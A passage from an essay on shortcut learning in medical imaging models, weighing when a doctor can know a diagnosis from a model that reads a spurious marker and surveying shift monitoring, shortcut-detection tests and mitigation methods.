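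The marker-only model also fails this test. If a sick patient whose X-ray has the token were replaced with a healthy one and the token stayed in place, the model would still output "sick". By this test, the doctor didn't know that the first patient was sick, even though the output was true and the model had a good record.

A model can use an irrelevant feature and still produce safe outputs. In Vandenburgh's example, a model must determine whether x is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant number y, which is either 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, depending on y. So y affects the calculation, and a tool for explaining models would reasonably report that y mattered, but the answer is always right. A medical model could similarly become more confident when a token is present without needing the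 token to reach its diagnosis. Finding that a model uses a shortcut therefore shows only that its outputs may be unsafe.

Outputs can also be unsafe without any shortcut. Vandenburgh describes a model that distinguishes Covid-19 patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid-19. The model's diagnoses can be safe where SARS is very rare, but in a hospital with many SARS patients even the correct ones are unsafe, because a patient with Covid-19 could easily have been a patient with SARS. Vandenburgh suggests treating the actual patient as a random draw from the local population. An error then counts as a close possibility if its probability, given the output, is above some threshold. If the threshold is 5% and there is 1 SARS patient for every 100 Covid-19 patients, about 1% of the "Covid-19" outputs are wrong and the rest are safe. With 20 SARS patients for every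 100, about 17% are wrong and none are safe.

### Which changes count as close

The bird test and the SARS test measure closeness differently, so a model can pass one and fail the other. The bird test changes the bird and keeps the background fixed, no matter how rarely warblers appear in front of water. In the SARS test, closeness depends on how often the mistaken case occurs locally.

They disagree most clearly about a hospital with a stricter rule for the token. Suppose its technicians add the token only after a laboratory has confirmed the disease, the laboratory never makes mistakes, and the software blocks the token in every other case. The marker-only model's "sick" outputs are then always right. The table compares this case with three models at the example hospital, including a version of the mixed model that outputs "sick" only when it finds both the marker and a cloudy patch.

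| Model | Bird test: "sick" outputs if healthy patients had the same marker | SARS test: share of "sick" outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marker only, example hospital | 100% | 31% |
| Patch only, example hospital | 20% | 53% |
| Marker and patch, example hospital | 20% | 11% |
| Marker only, strict hospital | 100% | 0% |

Both models that read only the marker do badly in the first column. In the second column, the patch model does worst, although it uses the lungs, and the marker-only model in the strict hospital does best. All three models at the example hospital give unsafe "sick" outputs by any sensible threshold. If the doctor there fails to know that a patient is sick, a doctor who relied on the patch model would fail too, so the shortcut isn't specifically the reason. The marker-only model's "healthy" outputs are wrong only 2.7% of the time, so they are safe at a threshold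 of 5% but not at 1%.

At the strict hospital, the second test seems to give the better answer. The token is on the image because the laboratory found the disease, so the output passes on the laboratory's result. If a doctor believes the output, the doctor is in much the same position as someone who learns from a medical bracelet that a stranger has diabetes. We would normally call that knowledge. It would be knowledge even if the doctor didn't know how the model worked, just as people can know the time from a watch without knowing how the watch works.

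Vandenburgh has a possible reply. In a footnote on the birds, Vandenburgh admits that animals and backgrounds are not independent, but suggests treating them as if they were because someone could change either one separately. Someone could also, in principle, defeat the lock on the strict hospital's software. But Vandenburgh rejects this kind of reasoning elsewhere. An adversary can often fool a model by altering an image imperceptibly, and Vandenburgh argues that this doesn't destroy knowledge unless the model is used where such attacks are likely. By the same reasoning, a token on a healthy patient's X-ray shouldn't destroy knowledge where it is very unlikely to occur. So safety, like reliability, is relative to an environment, and a shortcut-based belief can be safe where the shortcut and the disease could not easily have occurred separately.

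Average success doesn't settle whether a belief could easily have been false. Suppose a second hospital has the same perfect record as the strict one, but only because one technician habitually adds the token to confirmed cases. This morning the technician nearly switched to adding it to every image, which would have given the doctor "sick" outputs for healthy patients. The doctor's belief at this hospital could easily have been false, unlike the belief at the strict hospital, even though nobody could distinguish the two hospitals by their records.

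An average can also combine safe and unsafe beliefs. Suppose 98% of the "sick" outputs at a hospital are right, and all the errors come from one faulty scanner that supplies 4% of those outputs and is wrong half the time. The 98% figure is then too high for patients from the faulty scanner and too low for the others, for whom an error was never a close possibility.

Vandenburgh's threshold has the same limitation, because someone has to choose the local population from which to draw the patient, and that is Brandom's problem again. With safety, we at least know to look for whatever keeps the feature and the disease together in this place, but we don't know how much disruption to imagine.

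Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety at all. *Yes, Safety is in Danger* (Bogardus and Marxen, 2013) criticises an attempt to rescue the condition from a counterexample that Bogardus had published a year earlier, and the book chapter *Safety* discusses another putative counterexample, by Comesaña. For example, a clock may be working perfectly but could easily have broken a minute ago without anyone noticing. Someone who reads the time from it arguably knows the time, even though the belief could easily have been false. If so, the doctor at the hospital with the wavering technician may know that the patient is sick after all.

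### Every diagnostic sign is a proxy

Vandenburgh's argument also assumes that some features are the right ones for a model to use. A defender of the marker could object that no diagnostic test examines a disease directly. Doctors infer a disease from signs such as a fever or a cloudy patch on an X-ray, though either can occur without it. If the marker is a shortcut merely because it isn't the disease, then every other diagnostic sign is a shortcut too.

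Grote and colleagues concede that, outside textbook cases, it can be hard to tell whether a statistical relationship makes a model more robust or less robust, because people rarely know all the causes involved. There are at least three ways to distinguish the two kinds of relationship.

The most natural requirement is a causal link. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues against classifying birds by their background because putting a landbird in front of water doesn't turn it into a waterbird. As a general test, this excludes too much. It would rule out fever as a sign of infection, since bringing down a fever doesn't cure the infection. It works better to ask whether changing the disease would change the feature. Curing pneumonia clears the patch from the lung, but it doesn't remove a hospital's logo from the image.

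Markers on portable X-rays are a problem for this version. *Shortcuts causing bias in radiology artificial intelligence* (2023) lists the markers on portable X-rays taken in intensive care among the spurious features that models use instead of the disease. But the disease helps to cause these markers to appear, because patients too ill to move get portable X-rays. Requiring a causal link therefore allows a feature that radiologists regard as a standard shortcut. It also excludes legitimate evidence such as nicotine stains, which neither cause lung cancer nor result from it.

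Causal features don't necessarily generalize better to new domains, either. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they picked out the features that causally influence the outcome. Models that used all available features were more accurate in new domains than models that used only the causal ones. This result may not extend to X-rays, because the data were tables of facts about people, not medical images, and had no logos or tokens for a model to exploit. But it is evidence against assuming that a causal link guarantees stability.

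Stability across sites could itself be the criterion. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, define shortcuts with causal diagrams. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* summarises their definition as any predictor that is associated with the outcome and specific to a site, and gives the example of a hospital's watermark on an electrocardiogram. The review also describes a related approach, which separates predictors that behave the same way everywhere, such as age and family history, from those that vary with local practice, such as whether a patient takes statins.

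This criterion works well for the watermark, but a local laboratory test is a harder case. Suppose one hospital's laboratory measures a substance in the blood on its own scale, where any reading above 40 indicates disease. At another hospital, whose laboratory uses a different scale, a reading above 40 has no such meaning. A model that learned to diagnose disease from readings above 40 would fail there as badly as one that learned to read a token. Yet nobody at the first hospital would call the reading a shortcut, and a doctor who relied on it could know that a patient was sick. A developer needs stability to sell the model elsewhere, but it matters less to a doctor who works in one place.

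There is an explanation of why the laboratory reading and the cloudy patch accompany the disease, but there seems to be none for the token. This suggests a third criterion, that a feature is legitimate if people understand why it correlates with the disease. The criterion is close to Durán's requirement of fit with established knowledge.

The token is the hard case because the chest ward's technicians know exactly why it goes with the disease, and it is still a shortcut. Clubbed fingers, which have swollen and rounded tips, present the opposite difficulty. Doctors have treated them as a sign of lung disease since antiquity but still do not fully understand the mechanism.

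A better version of the criterion would be based on what the explanation implies about the sign's future reliability. Whatever makes fingertips swell in lung disease has done so for more than two thousand years, in patients who otherwise had little in common. The explanation of the token involves only the habits of a few technicians. If the example hospital adopted the strict hospital's laboratory rule and lock, the token would be as good a sign there as many that doctors learn in medical school.

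## What a user should believe after learning of the shortcut

Suppose a radiologist at the example hospital notices the token and tells the doctor that the marker-only model uses nothing else. The doctor has just believed a "sick" output about a patient who is in fact sick. If the token still appears as often as before among both sick and healthy patients, this patient still has a 69% probability of being sick. The news would matter much more if the technicians had also changed their habits.

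### Undercutting and rebutting

Philosophers call information that takes away a belief's justification a defeater. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the grounds for the belief support it. In Pollock's example of an undercutting defeater, an object looks red, which is normally a reason to believe that it is red. Someone who learns that red lights are shining on it, and that such lights can make things of other colours look red, can no longer rely on that reason. But the lights are not evidence that the object is some other colour.

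The two kinds can have the same effect on one patient. After the output "sick", the odds of sickness at the example hospital are 2.25. Suppose a blood test then comes back negative. If negative results are nine times as common among healthy patients as among sick ones, and the test is independent of the marker given disease status, the odds fall to 0.25, a probability of 20%. Suppose instead that there is no blood test, but the doctor learns that the technicians have started putting the token on a random half of all X-rays. The output's likelihood ratio is then 1 instead of 9, so the probability is again 20%.

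A rebutting defeater and an undercutting defeater have opposite effects for patients with the output "healthy". A negative blood test, which rebuts the belief that a patient is sick, lowers their probability of sickness from 2.7% to 0.3%. Learning that the token has become uninformative, which undercuts the output as evidence, raises it from 2.7% to 20%. A doctor who learns this should therefore worry less about patients with the output "sick" and more about those with the output "healthy".

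### Three things a doctor might learn

A warning that the model relies on a shortcut could mean several things, and they call for different responses.

| What the doctor learns | Ratio of "sick" | Probability of sickness after "sick" | Probability of sickness after "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the marker, which still goes with the disease here | 9 | 69% | 2.7% |
| The marker no longer goes with the disease here | 1 | 20% | 20% |
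| Nobody knows whether it does, but the doctor is 80% confident | 4.6 | 53% | 5.2% |

Learning only that the model reads the marker undermines some reasons for believing its output, but not all of them. The doctor can no longer believe the output on the grounds that the model seemed to examine the lungs as a radiologist would. It is still a good reason that 69% of "sick" outputs at this hospital had been right, and the model's use of the marker explains that record.

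The doctor already knew that 80 of the 260 "sick" outputs were wrong, and learning why doesn't increase that number. Learning of the shortcut therefore needn't make the doctor less confident in a "sick" output, even though it provides an undercutting defeater under Pollock's definition. That definition covers any reason to doubt that the output would have been "sick" only if the patient were sick, and a healthy patient on the chest ward would have got the same output.

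Learning of the shortcut can even leave the doctor better off, because the doctor can now check the corner of the X-ray for the marker. Seeing the marker directly is better evidence than the output of a model that sometimes misreads it, and makes that output redundant.

A ward doctor who has been double counting should respond to the same news by lowering the probability from 95% back to the ward's 69%, because the extra 26 points were never supported by evidence.

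Only the second of the three discoveries removes all support for the output. If the doctor learned that the token's frequencies had reversed, a "sick" output would become evidence of health, just as looking red would be evidence of being white under lights that swapped the two colors.

### When nobody knows whether the correlation holds

A hospital might adopt the model before anyone has asked how its own technicians use the token. Suppose a doctor there is 80% confident that the token's frequencies are the same as at the example hospital. Otherwise, the doctor thinks, the token is on a random half of all images. The prevalence is 20% either way. The probability of seeing the marker is then an average over the two possibilities:

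P(marker | sick) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

P(marker | healthy) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18

The likelihood ratio of "sick" is 0.82 / 0.18, about 4.6. This raises the odds of sickness from 0.25 to 1.14, a probability of 53%.

A "sick" output is also evidence about whether the correlation holds at the hospital. The model outputs "sick" for 26% of patients if the correlation holds and for 50% if it doesn't, so a single "sick" output should lower the doctor's confidence in the correlation from 80% to about 68%. Averaging the two final probabilities, 69% and 20%, with this updated weight gives 53%. Using the original weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 59%, which is too high. The original weights would be right if the alternative were a token on a random 26% of images, because "sick" outputs would then be equally common either way.

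The doctor might also have no idea which possibility is more likely, perhaps because two equally trustworthy technicians give opposite accounts. Pollock discusses a similar case in which one friend says it is raining and another, equally reliable, says it is sunny. Pollock thinks a rational person believes neither and should take that ignorance into account when deciding what to do. Picking a side at random may be fine for choosing a picnic site, but it could be disastrous in medicine, where treating the wrong disease may do more harm than waiting.

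The output is still informative to a user who suspends judgement about the technicians. At 50% confidence the ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, about 2.3, so a "sick" output raises the probability of sickness from 20% to 37%. That may well be enough to justify another test.

### Why more outputs do not remove the doubt

The doctor would also get a ratio of 4.6 after learning that the correlation was broken for a random fifth of the X-rays, those from a second site. For a single patient, the two situations are equivalent. In both, the probability that an output is wrong is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%, so the doctor should expect 180 errors among 1,000 patients.

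With two sites, the errors are independent, and the total will almost certainly be between 150 and 210. With one hospital whose habits are unknown, every patient's output depends on the same unknown fact, so there is an 80% chance of about 100 errors and a 20% chance of about 500. A hospital that could cope with 180 errors may not cope with 500, and treating more patients does not reduce the 20% risk.

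Because the errors cluster, one confirmed mistake makes it more likely that the output for the next patient is also wrong. The probability that two outputs from the same site are both wrong is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.058. Dividing this by 0.18, the probability that the first is wrong, gives a 32% chance that the second is wrong if the first was. If the outputs came from different sites, that chance would still be 18%.

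A developer who sells the model to many hospitals with unrelated practices can expect the errors to average out across them, but this does not help patients at a hospital where the correlation has broken.

Counting the "sick" outputs may not reveal which kind of hospital this is, and a careless doctor could mistake the outputs for a record of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Jonathan Vogel in which a driver, Roxanne, believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again, and after many readings she decides that the gauge is reliable. A doctor who recorded every output as a diagnosis and later checked the outputs against those records would likewise find the model right every time, at any hospital. One suggested explanation of Roxanne's mistake is that her investigation could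 never have produced evidence against the gauge. To settle the doubt about the token, someone has to find out which patients are sick without using the model, or ask the technicians.

### Why defeat is a problem for reliabilists

If the doctor learns that the correlation has broken, and it really has, reliabilists can easily explain why the outputs no longer justify belief. They have more trouble with false warnings. In the strict hospital, software blocks the token until a laboratory has confirmed the disease, so every "sick" output is right. A trustworthy colleague tells a doctor there that the hospital has removed the lock and now puts the token on a random half of all images, but the colleague has confused this hospital with another. If the doctor ignores the warning and believes the next "sick" output, the process that produced the belief is as reliable as ever. But most people would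 probably say the doctor is no longer justified.

Goldman anticipated this in 1979 with the case of Jones, whose parents tell him a made-up story that he had amnesia when he was seven and later developed false memories of that time. Jones has excellent reason to trust them, but he goes on believing his memories, which are genuine. Goldman judged these beliefs unjustified and added the condition that a belief is justified only if the person had no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief if they had also used it. Jones could have used such a process by taking account of what his parents said, and the doctor could have done so by listening to the colleague. Goldman did not count gathering new evidence as an available process, so a doctor who has had no warning doesn't lose justification merely because a call to the technicians would have raised doubts.

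Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism’s Troubles with Defeat*, argues that Goldman's condition excludes some justified beliefs and allows some unjustified ones. In one example, Harry sees a tree in front of him and believes that it is there. He is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger would have advised in 1975, when Unger was a sceptic. If Harry thought about it, he would correctly predict that Unger would tell him to suspend judgement about the tree, and he would follow that advice. Harry's belief is therefore unjustified under Goldman's condition, although he has no good reason to doubt that he sees a tree.

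In the opposite case, Masha tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening. Victor, the head of the department, then tells him that it has cancelled the search. Clarence hates Victor so much that he cannot believe anything Victor says. No available process would change his mind, so under Goldman's condition his belief that there will be an opening stays justified. By the same reasoning, a doctor's belief could stay justified because the doctor is unable to listen to colleagues.

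In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor adds the problem of defeaters that are themselves defeated. Suppose a second colleague explains that the first was thinking of another hospital. The doctor should be able to believe the output again. But trusting the first colleague is still a generally reliable process that the doctor could use, so the belief is still unjustified under Goldman's condition.

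One of Beddor's solutions defines defeat in terms of reasons, and defines basic reasons as the inputs to reliable processes. An undercutting defeater is a reason to believe that one's other reasons do not indicate the truth. Beddor borrows a procedure from Pollock to work out which reasons survive. Every reason counts at the first stage. At each later stage, a reason counts unless a reason that counted at the previous stage defeats it. At the second stage, the first colleague's warning defeats the model's output, and the second colleague's correction defeats the warning. The output therefore counts again from the third stage onwards.

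*Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) instead changes which beliefs reliabilists compare. In its main example, Una and Bianca each measure the temperature on Mars with a reliable thermometer and believe the reading. Bianca takes a second reading, which disagrees, and ignores it. Both beliefs would be false in exactly the same situations, those where the first reading was wrong, so Bianca's seems no less reliable than Una's. The paper proposes comparing Bianca's belief with beliefs that people hold in a similar overall state of mind, including any evidence they have ignored. Beliefs held against a conflicting second reading are true only about half the time, so on this comparison Bianca's belief is less reliable.

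The same comparison applies to the doctor at the strict hospital. Suppose four in five such warnings are true, and that where a warning is false, the token is on the X-rays of 90% of sick patients and no healthy ones. With a prevalence of 20%, only about 27% of the "sick" outputs that follow a warning are right. The doctor's belief should be grouped with beliefs based on "sick" outputs that follow a warning, even though every "sick" output at this hospital is right.

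However, counting ignored evidence can also make bad beliefs look good. Suppose someone believes a remark was stupid because they dislike the speaker, then hears excellent reasons to think it was stupid and ignores them. People with such reasons are usually right, but this person's belief still seems unjustified. *Reliabilism and Defeat* therefore requires a belief to be both locally reliable, meaning that beliefs with a similar causal history are mostly true, and globally reliable, meaning that beliefs held in a similar overall state of mind are mostly true. Both conditions must also hold for largely the same reason.

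This requirement fits a doctor who knows about the marker and keeps using the outputs where the correlation holds. The correlation explains both why the outputs are a good guide and why a person with the doctor's information would expect them to be. The paper leaves open exactly what makes two states of mind similar, so choosing a reference class remains difficult.

Some philosophers think that reliabilists should give up on defeat instead. Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, raise several difficulties for the view that knowledge requires the absence of defeaters. If they are right, the doctor who ignores the false warning may still know that the patient is sick. But a doctor who ignored every such warning would be badly wrong at hospitals where the warnings were true. A doctor who can't tell true warnings from false ones should therefore take them seriously, whatever the right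 account of knowledge is.

### Outputs that were right

Learning of the shortcut does not change which past outputs were right. At the example hospital, 180 of the 260 "sick" outputs were right, and that record still supports a 69% chance that the next "sick" output there is right, as long as the technicians keep to their habits.

A doctor has to reconsider past patients if the correlation broke before anyone noticed. Suppose the token has been on a random half of images for the last 1,000 patients. The model gave 500 of them the output "sick", and 100 of those 500 are sick. If the doctor believed every "sick" output and now suspends judgement about all 500 patients, the doctor gives up 400 false beliefs and 100 true ones. Goldman accepts a similar loss in Jones's case. If Jones had trusted his parents, he would have given up some true beliefs, but he had no way of knowing that. The doctor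 can't tell which 100 patients are sick either, except where another test has since confirmed the disease. Those confirmed beliefs no longer depend on the model's output.

The discovery also changes what the doctor can infer from the old record about other hospitals. Suppose that, before learning about the marker, the doctor thought the model was equally likely to rely on signs of disease in the lungs or on something local. Either would explain the record. The doctor was 95% confident that the model's accuracy would carry over to a new hospital if it relied on the lungs, and 50% confident if it relied on something local. If its accuracy did not carry over, the model would be as likely to output "sick" as "healthy" for every patient.

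Before learning of the shortcut, the doctor was 72.5% confident overall that the accuracy would carry over, and a "sick" output at a new hospital with the same prevalence would have supported a 48% probability of disease. Once the doctor knows that the model reads the marker, the confidence drops to 50% and the probability to 37%. At the example hospital, the probability of disease given a "sick" output is 69% both before and after. The number of past successes hasn't changed, but it is no longer a reason to think the model has learned to recognise the disease.

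### Whether the belief was ever well founded

Some would say that the discovery can't take away the doctor's justification, because a belief held for an irrelevant reason was never well founded. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Arthur, who justifiedly believes something that logically implies a further claim, but believes the further claim only because he hopes it is true. His belief in the further claim is unjustified because he doesn't base it on the good grounds he has. According to this objection, the doctor's belief is also unjustified, because it came from a piece of metal in the corner of the image, even if the patient's lungs contain excellent evidence of disease.

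The comparison with Arthur fails where the token correlates with the disease. Arthur's hopes do not tend to match the truth, whereas the token is nine times as common among sick patients as among healthy ones. The token has nothing to do with how the disease works, but it is evidence of who has it. The doctor also believed the output for a good reason, its record at this hospital.

People ordinarily judge instruments this way. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* considers judging our own reasoning the same way, and argues that this can't make sense of cases where people are rationally unsure what rationality requires. The doctor's uncertainty is simpler because it concerns only what the technicians do with a token.

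The objection does apply to a doctor who had no record to go on and trusted the model only because a brochure claimed, without evidence, that it examined the lungs. Even if the output happened to be right, the doctor's belief in it rested on a false claim that the doctor had no good reason to accept. If this doctor learns that the model reads the marker and that 180 of the 260 patients with the marker were sick, the doctor has a good reason to believe the output for the first time.

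## How to check and widen the range in which a model can be relied on

A doctor who knowingly relies on the marker-only model needs a way to tell whether the token still predicts the disease. The easiest check is to count how often the model outputs "sick", which requires no diagnoses. At the example hospital the rate is 26%. If the technicians began putting the token on half of all images, regardless of disease, the rate would rise to 50%. Among 100 X-rays, the number of "sick" outputs would rise from about 26 to about 50, give or take 4 or 5 in each case, so a batch of that size would almost always reveal the change.

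### Checks without diagnoses

The rate of "sick" outputs can also stay the same when the correlation breaks, for example if the token is on a random 26% of images. A higher rate may be harmless. If the chest ward grew until it supplied half of all X-rays, the rate would also rise to 50%, but "sick" outputs would be right as often as before.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, finds that most research on shifts detects them without assessing their effect on performance. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between detecting a shift and assessing its effect for alarms in chest radiography.

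A second model can supply some of the missing information. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a method that tracks disagreement between models on new cases without diagnoses. The paper proves that D3M flags shifts that lower performance but not other shifts. To see why disagreement might help, suppose the hospital also runs the model that uses only the cloudy patch in the lung, and counts how often the two models give different outputs.

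| Setting | "Sick" outputs from the marker-only model | Disagreement with the lung model | "Sick" outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example hospital | 26% | 28% | 69% |
| Token on a random 26% of images | 26% | 40% | 20% |
| Enlarged chest ward | 50% | 33% | 69% |
| Token on a random half of images | 50% | 50% | 20% |

When the token becomes random, it no longer tends to appear on the same images as the patch, so the models disagree more often. The increase in disagreement reveals the break, which can't be detected from the rate alone. But disagreement would also increase if other lung conditions became more common among patients without the disease, and the fault would then be in the lung model.

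No check that uses only images can detect every change that makes a model unreliable. Two hospitals could have exactly the same mix of X-rays but different diagnoses for them, so any proof that such a check works has to assume this doesn't happen. Such checks are still useful as early warnings, and Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested three of them for that purpose in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. One case they had in mind was a model developed on varied data but then used mostly at hospitals with poorer imaging.

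### What a few diagnoses add

Suppose the hospital picks 50 patients whom other tests have shown to be sick and 50 shown to be healthy, and checks their X-rays for the token. If the correlation holds, the hospital should find about 45 tokens among the sick and 5 among the healthy. If the token is on a random half of images, the hospital should find about 25 in each group, and if the token is on a random 26%, about 13 in each. Chance would hardly ever make the first result look like either of the others.

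But a hundred patients are too few to measure the likelihood ratio well. Even if the hospital finds exactly 45 and 5, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3.9 to 21. That barely includes 4, the true ratio when a quarter of the X-rays come from a site where the correlation is broken. With 500 patients in each group, the interval would narrow to between 6.9 and 11.7 and rule out a partial break of that size.

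The hospital also has to check patients whom the model called healthy, because doctors who follow up only the "sick" outputs never find the sick patients without a token. The British paper *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of the images that a program calls normal. At the example hospital, 100 "healthy" outputs should include about 3 sick patients while the correlation holds and about 20 once the token is random, whether the token is on 26% of images or on half.

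Diagnoses are often slow or expensive to get. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore divides monitoring into two stages, testing for changes in the data and testing for changes in accuracy. Only the second needs diagnoses. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tries to get more information from a few human labels by combining them with a second model's predictions. In one experiment, the researchers monitored a small medical language model while gradually mixing questions from another field into the medical ones. In tests on images, their method did better than all the alternatives they compared it with, including when the shift grew and then shrank.

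### Tests for shortcut use

These checks require someone to suspect the token already. If nobody does, developers can hide the part of the image that ought to matter and see whether the model still works. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They made four altered versions of each image. Two hid the lungs, either along their outline or with a rectangle, and the other two showed only the lungs, cut out in the same two ways. They trained networks on each version and on the full images, then tested each network on every version.

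The networks trained on full images detected pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with an AUC of 0.86 when the outlined lungs were hidden. When only the outlined lungs were visible, the AUC was 0.47, about chance. The networks may still have been detecting the disease, because the fluid collects at the edge of the lungs and much of it may have been outside the outline. With the whole rectangle visible, the AUC was 0.91.

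Other results are harder to explain that way. Networks that were both trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle hidden still scored at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. Sourget and colleagues also showed a radiology resident images with the lungs hidden. The resident found two of the 35 conditions present, and one of them was an enlarged heart that was still visible. So the rest of the image contains information that predicts the diagnosis and that a doctor wouldn't use, although this doesn't prove that the networks trained on full images used it.

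Masking can also understate how much a model relies on a region. The mixed model from the example hospital, which uses both the marker and the patch, has an AUC of about 0.94. Hiding the lungs lowers it only to 0.90, but hiding the corner with the marker lowers it to 0.75. The AUC stays high when the lungs are hidden because the model can still use the marker, so someone who ran only the first test might think that the lungs hardly mattered.

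Masking cannot reveal a shortcut inside the region of interest. Sourget and colleagues ran the same test on photographs of the retina, where doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. Networks trained and tested without the disc had AUCs close to chance (0.58 or 0.44), and those given only the disc reached 0.78. The researchers then enlarged the cut-out around the disc for one group of patients at a time. For glaucoma patients, the smallest enlargement raised the AUC of the disc-only networks to 1.0. These networks were evidently sensitive to the size of the disc, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma.

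The most convincing of these tests is to alter a suspected feature and leave the rest of the image alone, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers between Covid-19 X-rays. But it only works for features that someone has thought of. It also shows whether the model uses a feature, but not whether that use leads to errors. In the strict hospital, where software blocks the token until a laboratory confirms the disease, erasing the token would flip every "sick" output to "healthy", even though the original outputs were all right.

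Researchers often compare a model's scores on patients with and without the feature, but this test can miss even heavy reliance on it. The mixed model has an AUC of 0.75 both among patients with the marker and among patients without it, because within each group only the patch separates the sick from the healthy. The two scores are equal even though the marker affects the model's output more than the patch does. The small gap that Pedersen and colleagues found between X-rays with and without chest drains would therefore be weak evidence that MedCLIP doesn't rely on drains, even if their drain labels had been accurate.

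A more informative test compares sick patients who lack the feature with healthy patients who have it. The mixed model has an AUC of 0 on this test because it ranks every healthy patient with the marker above every sick patient without it. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built such a test for collapsed lungs. In their training data, 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, and 25% of the others did. An ordinary network scored 0.995 on sick patients with drains and healthy patients without them, but 0.23 on sick patients without drains and healthy patients with them. Their test sets were small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

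People can't see some shortcuts, such as the features from which a network can tell a patient's sex. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method for finding where in the image such a shortcut lies. OSCAR compares three networks: the one being investigated, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex. For each network, it computes heat maps of the parts of the images that influence the output, divides the images into regions, and ranks the regions by their typical importance. It then measures how closely the investigated network's ranking matches the attribute network's, after removing any similarity the balanced network can explain.

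In one experiment, 4,975 of the 5,000 training X-rays with an effusion came from women and 4,975 of the 5,000 without one came from men. The remaining correlation between the rankings was about 0.9 for one type of network and 0.8 for another, and it fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced. OSCAR needs every training image to be labelled for the attribute and aligned with the others. Because it averages over the dataset, it may also miss a shortcut that a model uses for only some patients.

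OSCAR also depends on the quality of the heat maps, but these can reveal things that accuracy doesn't. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks that diagnosed breast ultrasound images with similar accuracy, 89% and 86%. The most relevant patch of the image was inside the box around the lesion only 7% of the time for the first network and 69% for the second.

Achara and colleagues warn about a quicker test, which checks whether a simple classifier can read the attribute from a network's internal features. A network can contain information about a shortcut without using it. The classifier could read sex almost as well from the balanced network (an AUC of 0.91) as from the biased one (0.92), yet the balanced network did much better on its worst-off group of patients.

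### Ways of removing the dependence

A developer who knows about the token can rebalance the training data so that the token no longer predicts the disease. At the example hospital, 20 sick patients lack the token and 80 healthy ones have it. If the network sees each of these 100 patients nine times, the token becomes equally common among the sick and the healthy, and reading it no longer lowers the training error. But the network still has only 20 patients from whom to learn what the disease looks like without the token.

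Transfer learning, which reuses what a network has learned from one task for another, can help a network avoid relying on a shortcut. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, using patients with acute respiratory failure. The task was to detect heart failure, but in the training data heart failure and old age always went together. They first trained a network on two large public collections and on a pneumonia task without this unwanted correlation, then froze all but the last layer and trained that layer on the heart failure data. On 111 test patients without the correlation, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for a network trained in the ordinary way. The last layer could only combine features that the frozen layers already extracted, and training had not selected those features for their link with age in the heart failure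 data.

This works only if the frozen layers don't make the shortcut easy to read. Kina and Petersen trained small classifiers on two frozen medical foundation models and found that both classifiers used chest drains as a shortcut. Their AUCs were about 0.90 for patients who fitted the pattern in the training data, but 0.57 and 0.64 for those who didn't.

Another approach is to separate information about the disease from information about shortcuts inside the network. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) divides a network's internal features into one part that predicts the disease and others that predict known shortcuts, such as sex or the source of the image. Training penalises mutual information between the disease part and the others. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and is zero when the two are independent. The penalty pushes information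 about the shortcuts out of the part that makes the diagnosis. The method still requires someone to identify the shortcuts in advance.

Müller and Berens compared methods of this type on three datasets. In the first, the network has to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, and the shortcut is the thickness of the pen stroke. In the second, it has to diagnose effusion from chest X-rays, and the shortcut is the patient's sex. In the third, it has to detect deposits called drusen in retinal scans, and the shortcut is an artificial filter. The shortcut matched the label in 95% of cases in the training data, but in only 5% in the reversed test data. The table gives the AUC for some of the methods. Distance correlation is another measure of dependence, and adversarial training penalizes features from which the shortcut is easy to predict.

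| Method | Digits, reversed | X-rays, original test set | X-rays, reversed | Retinal scans, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation penalty | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
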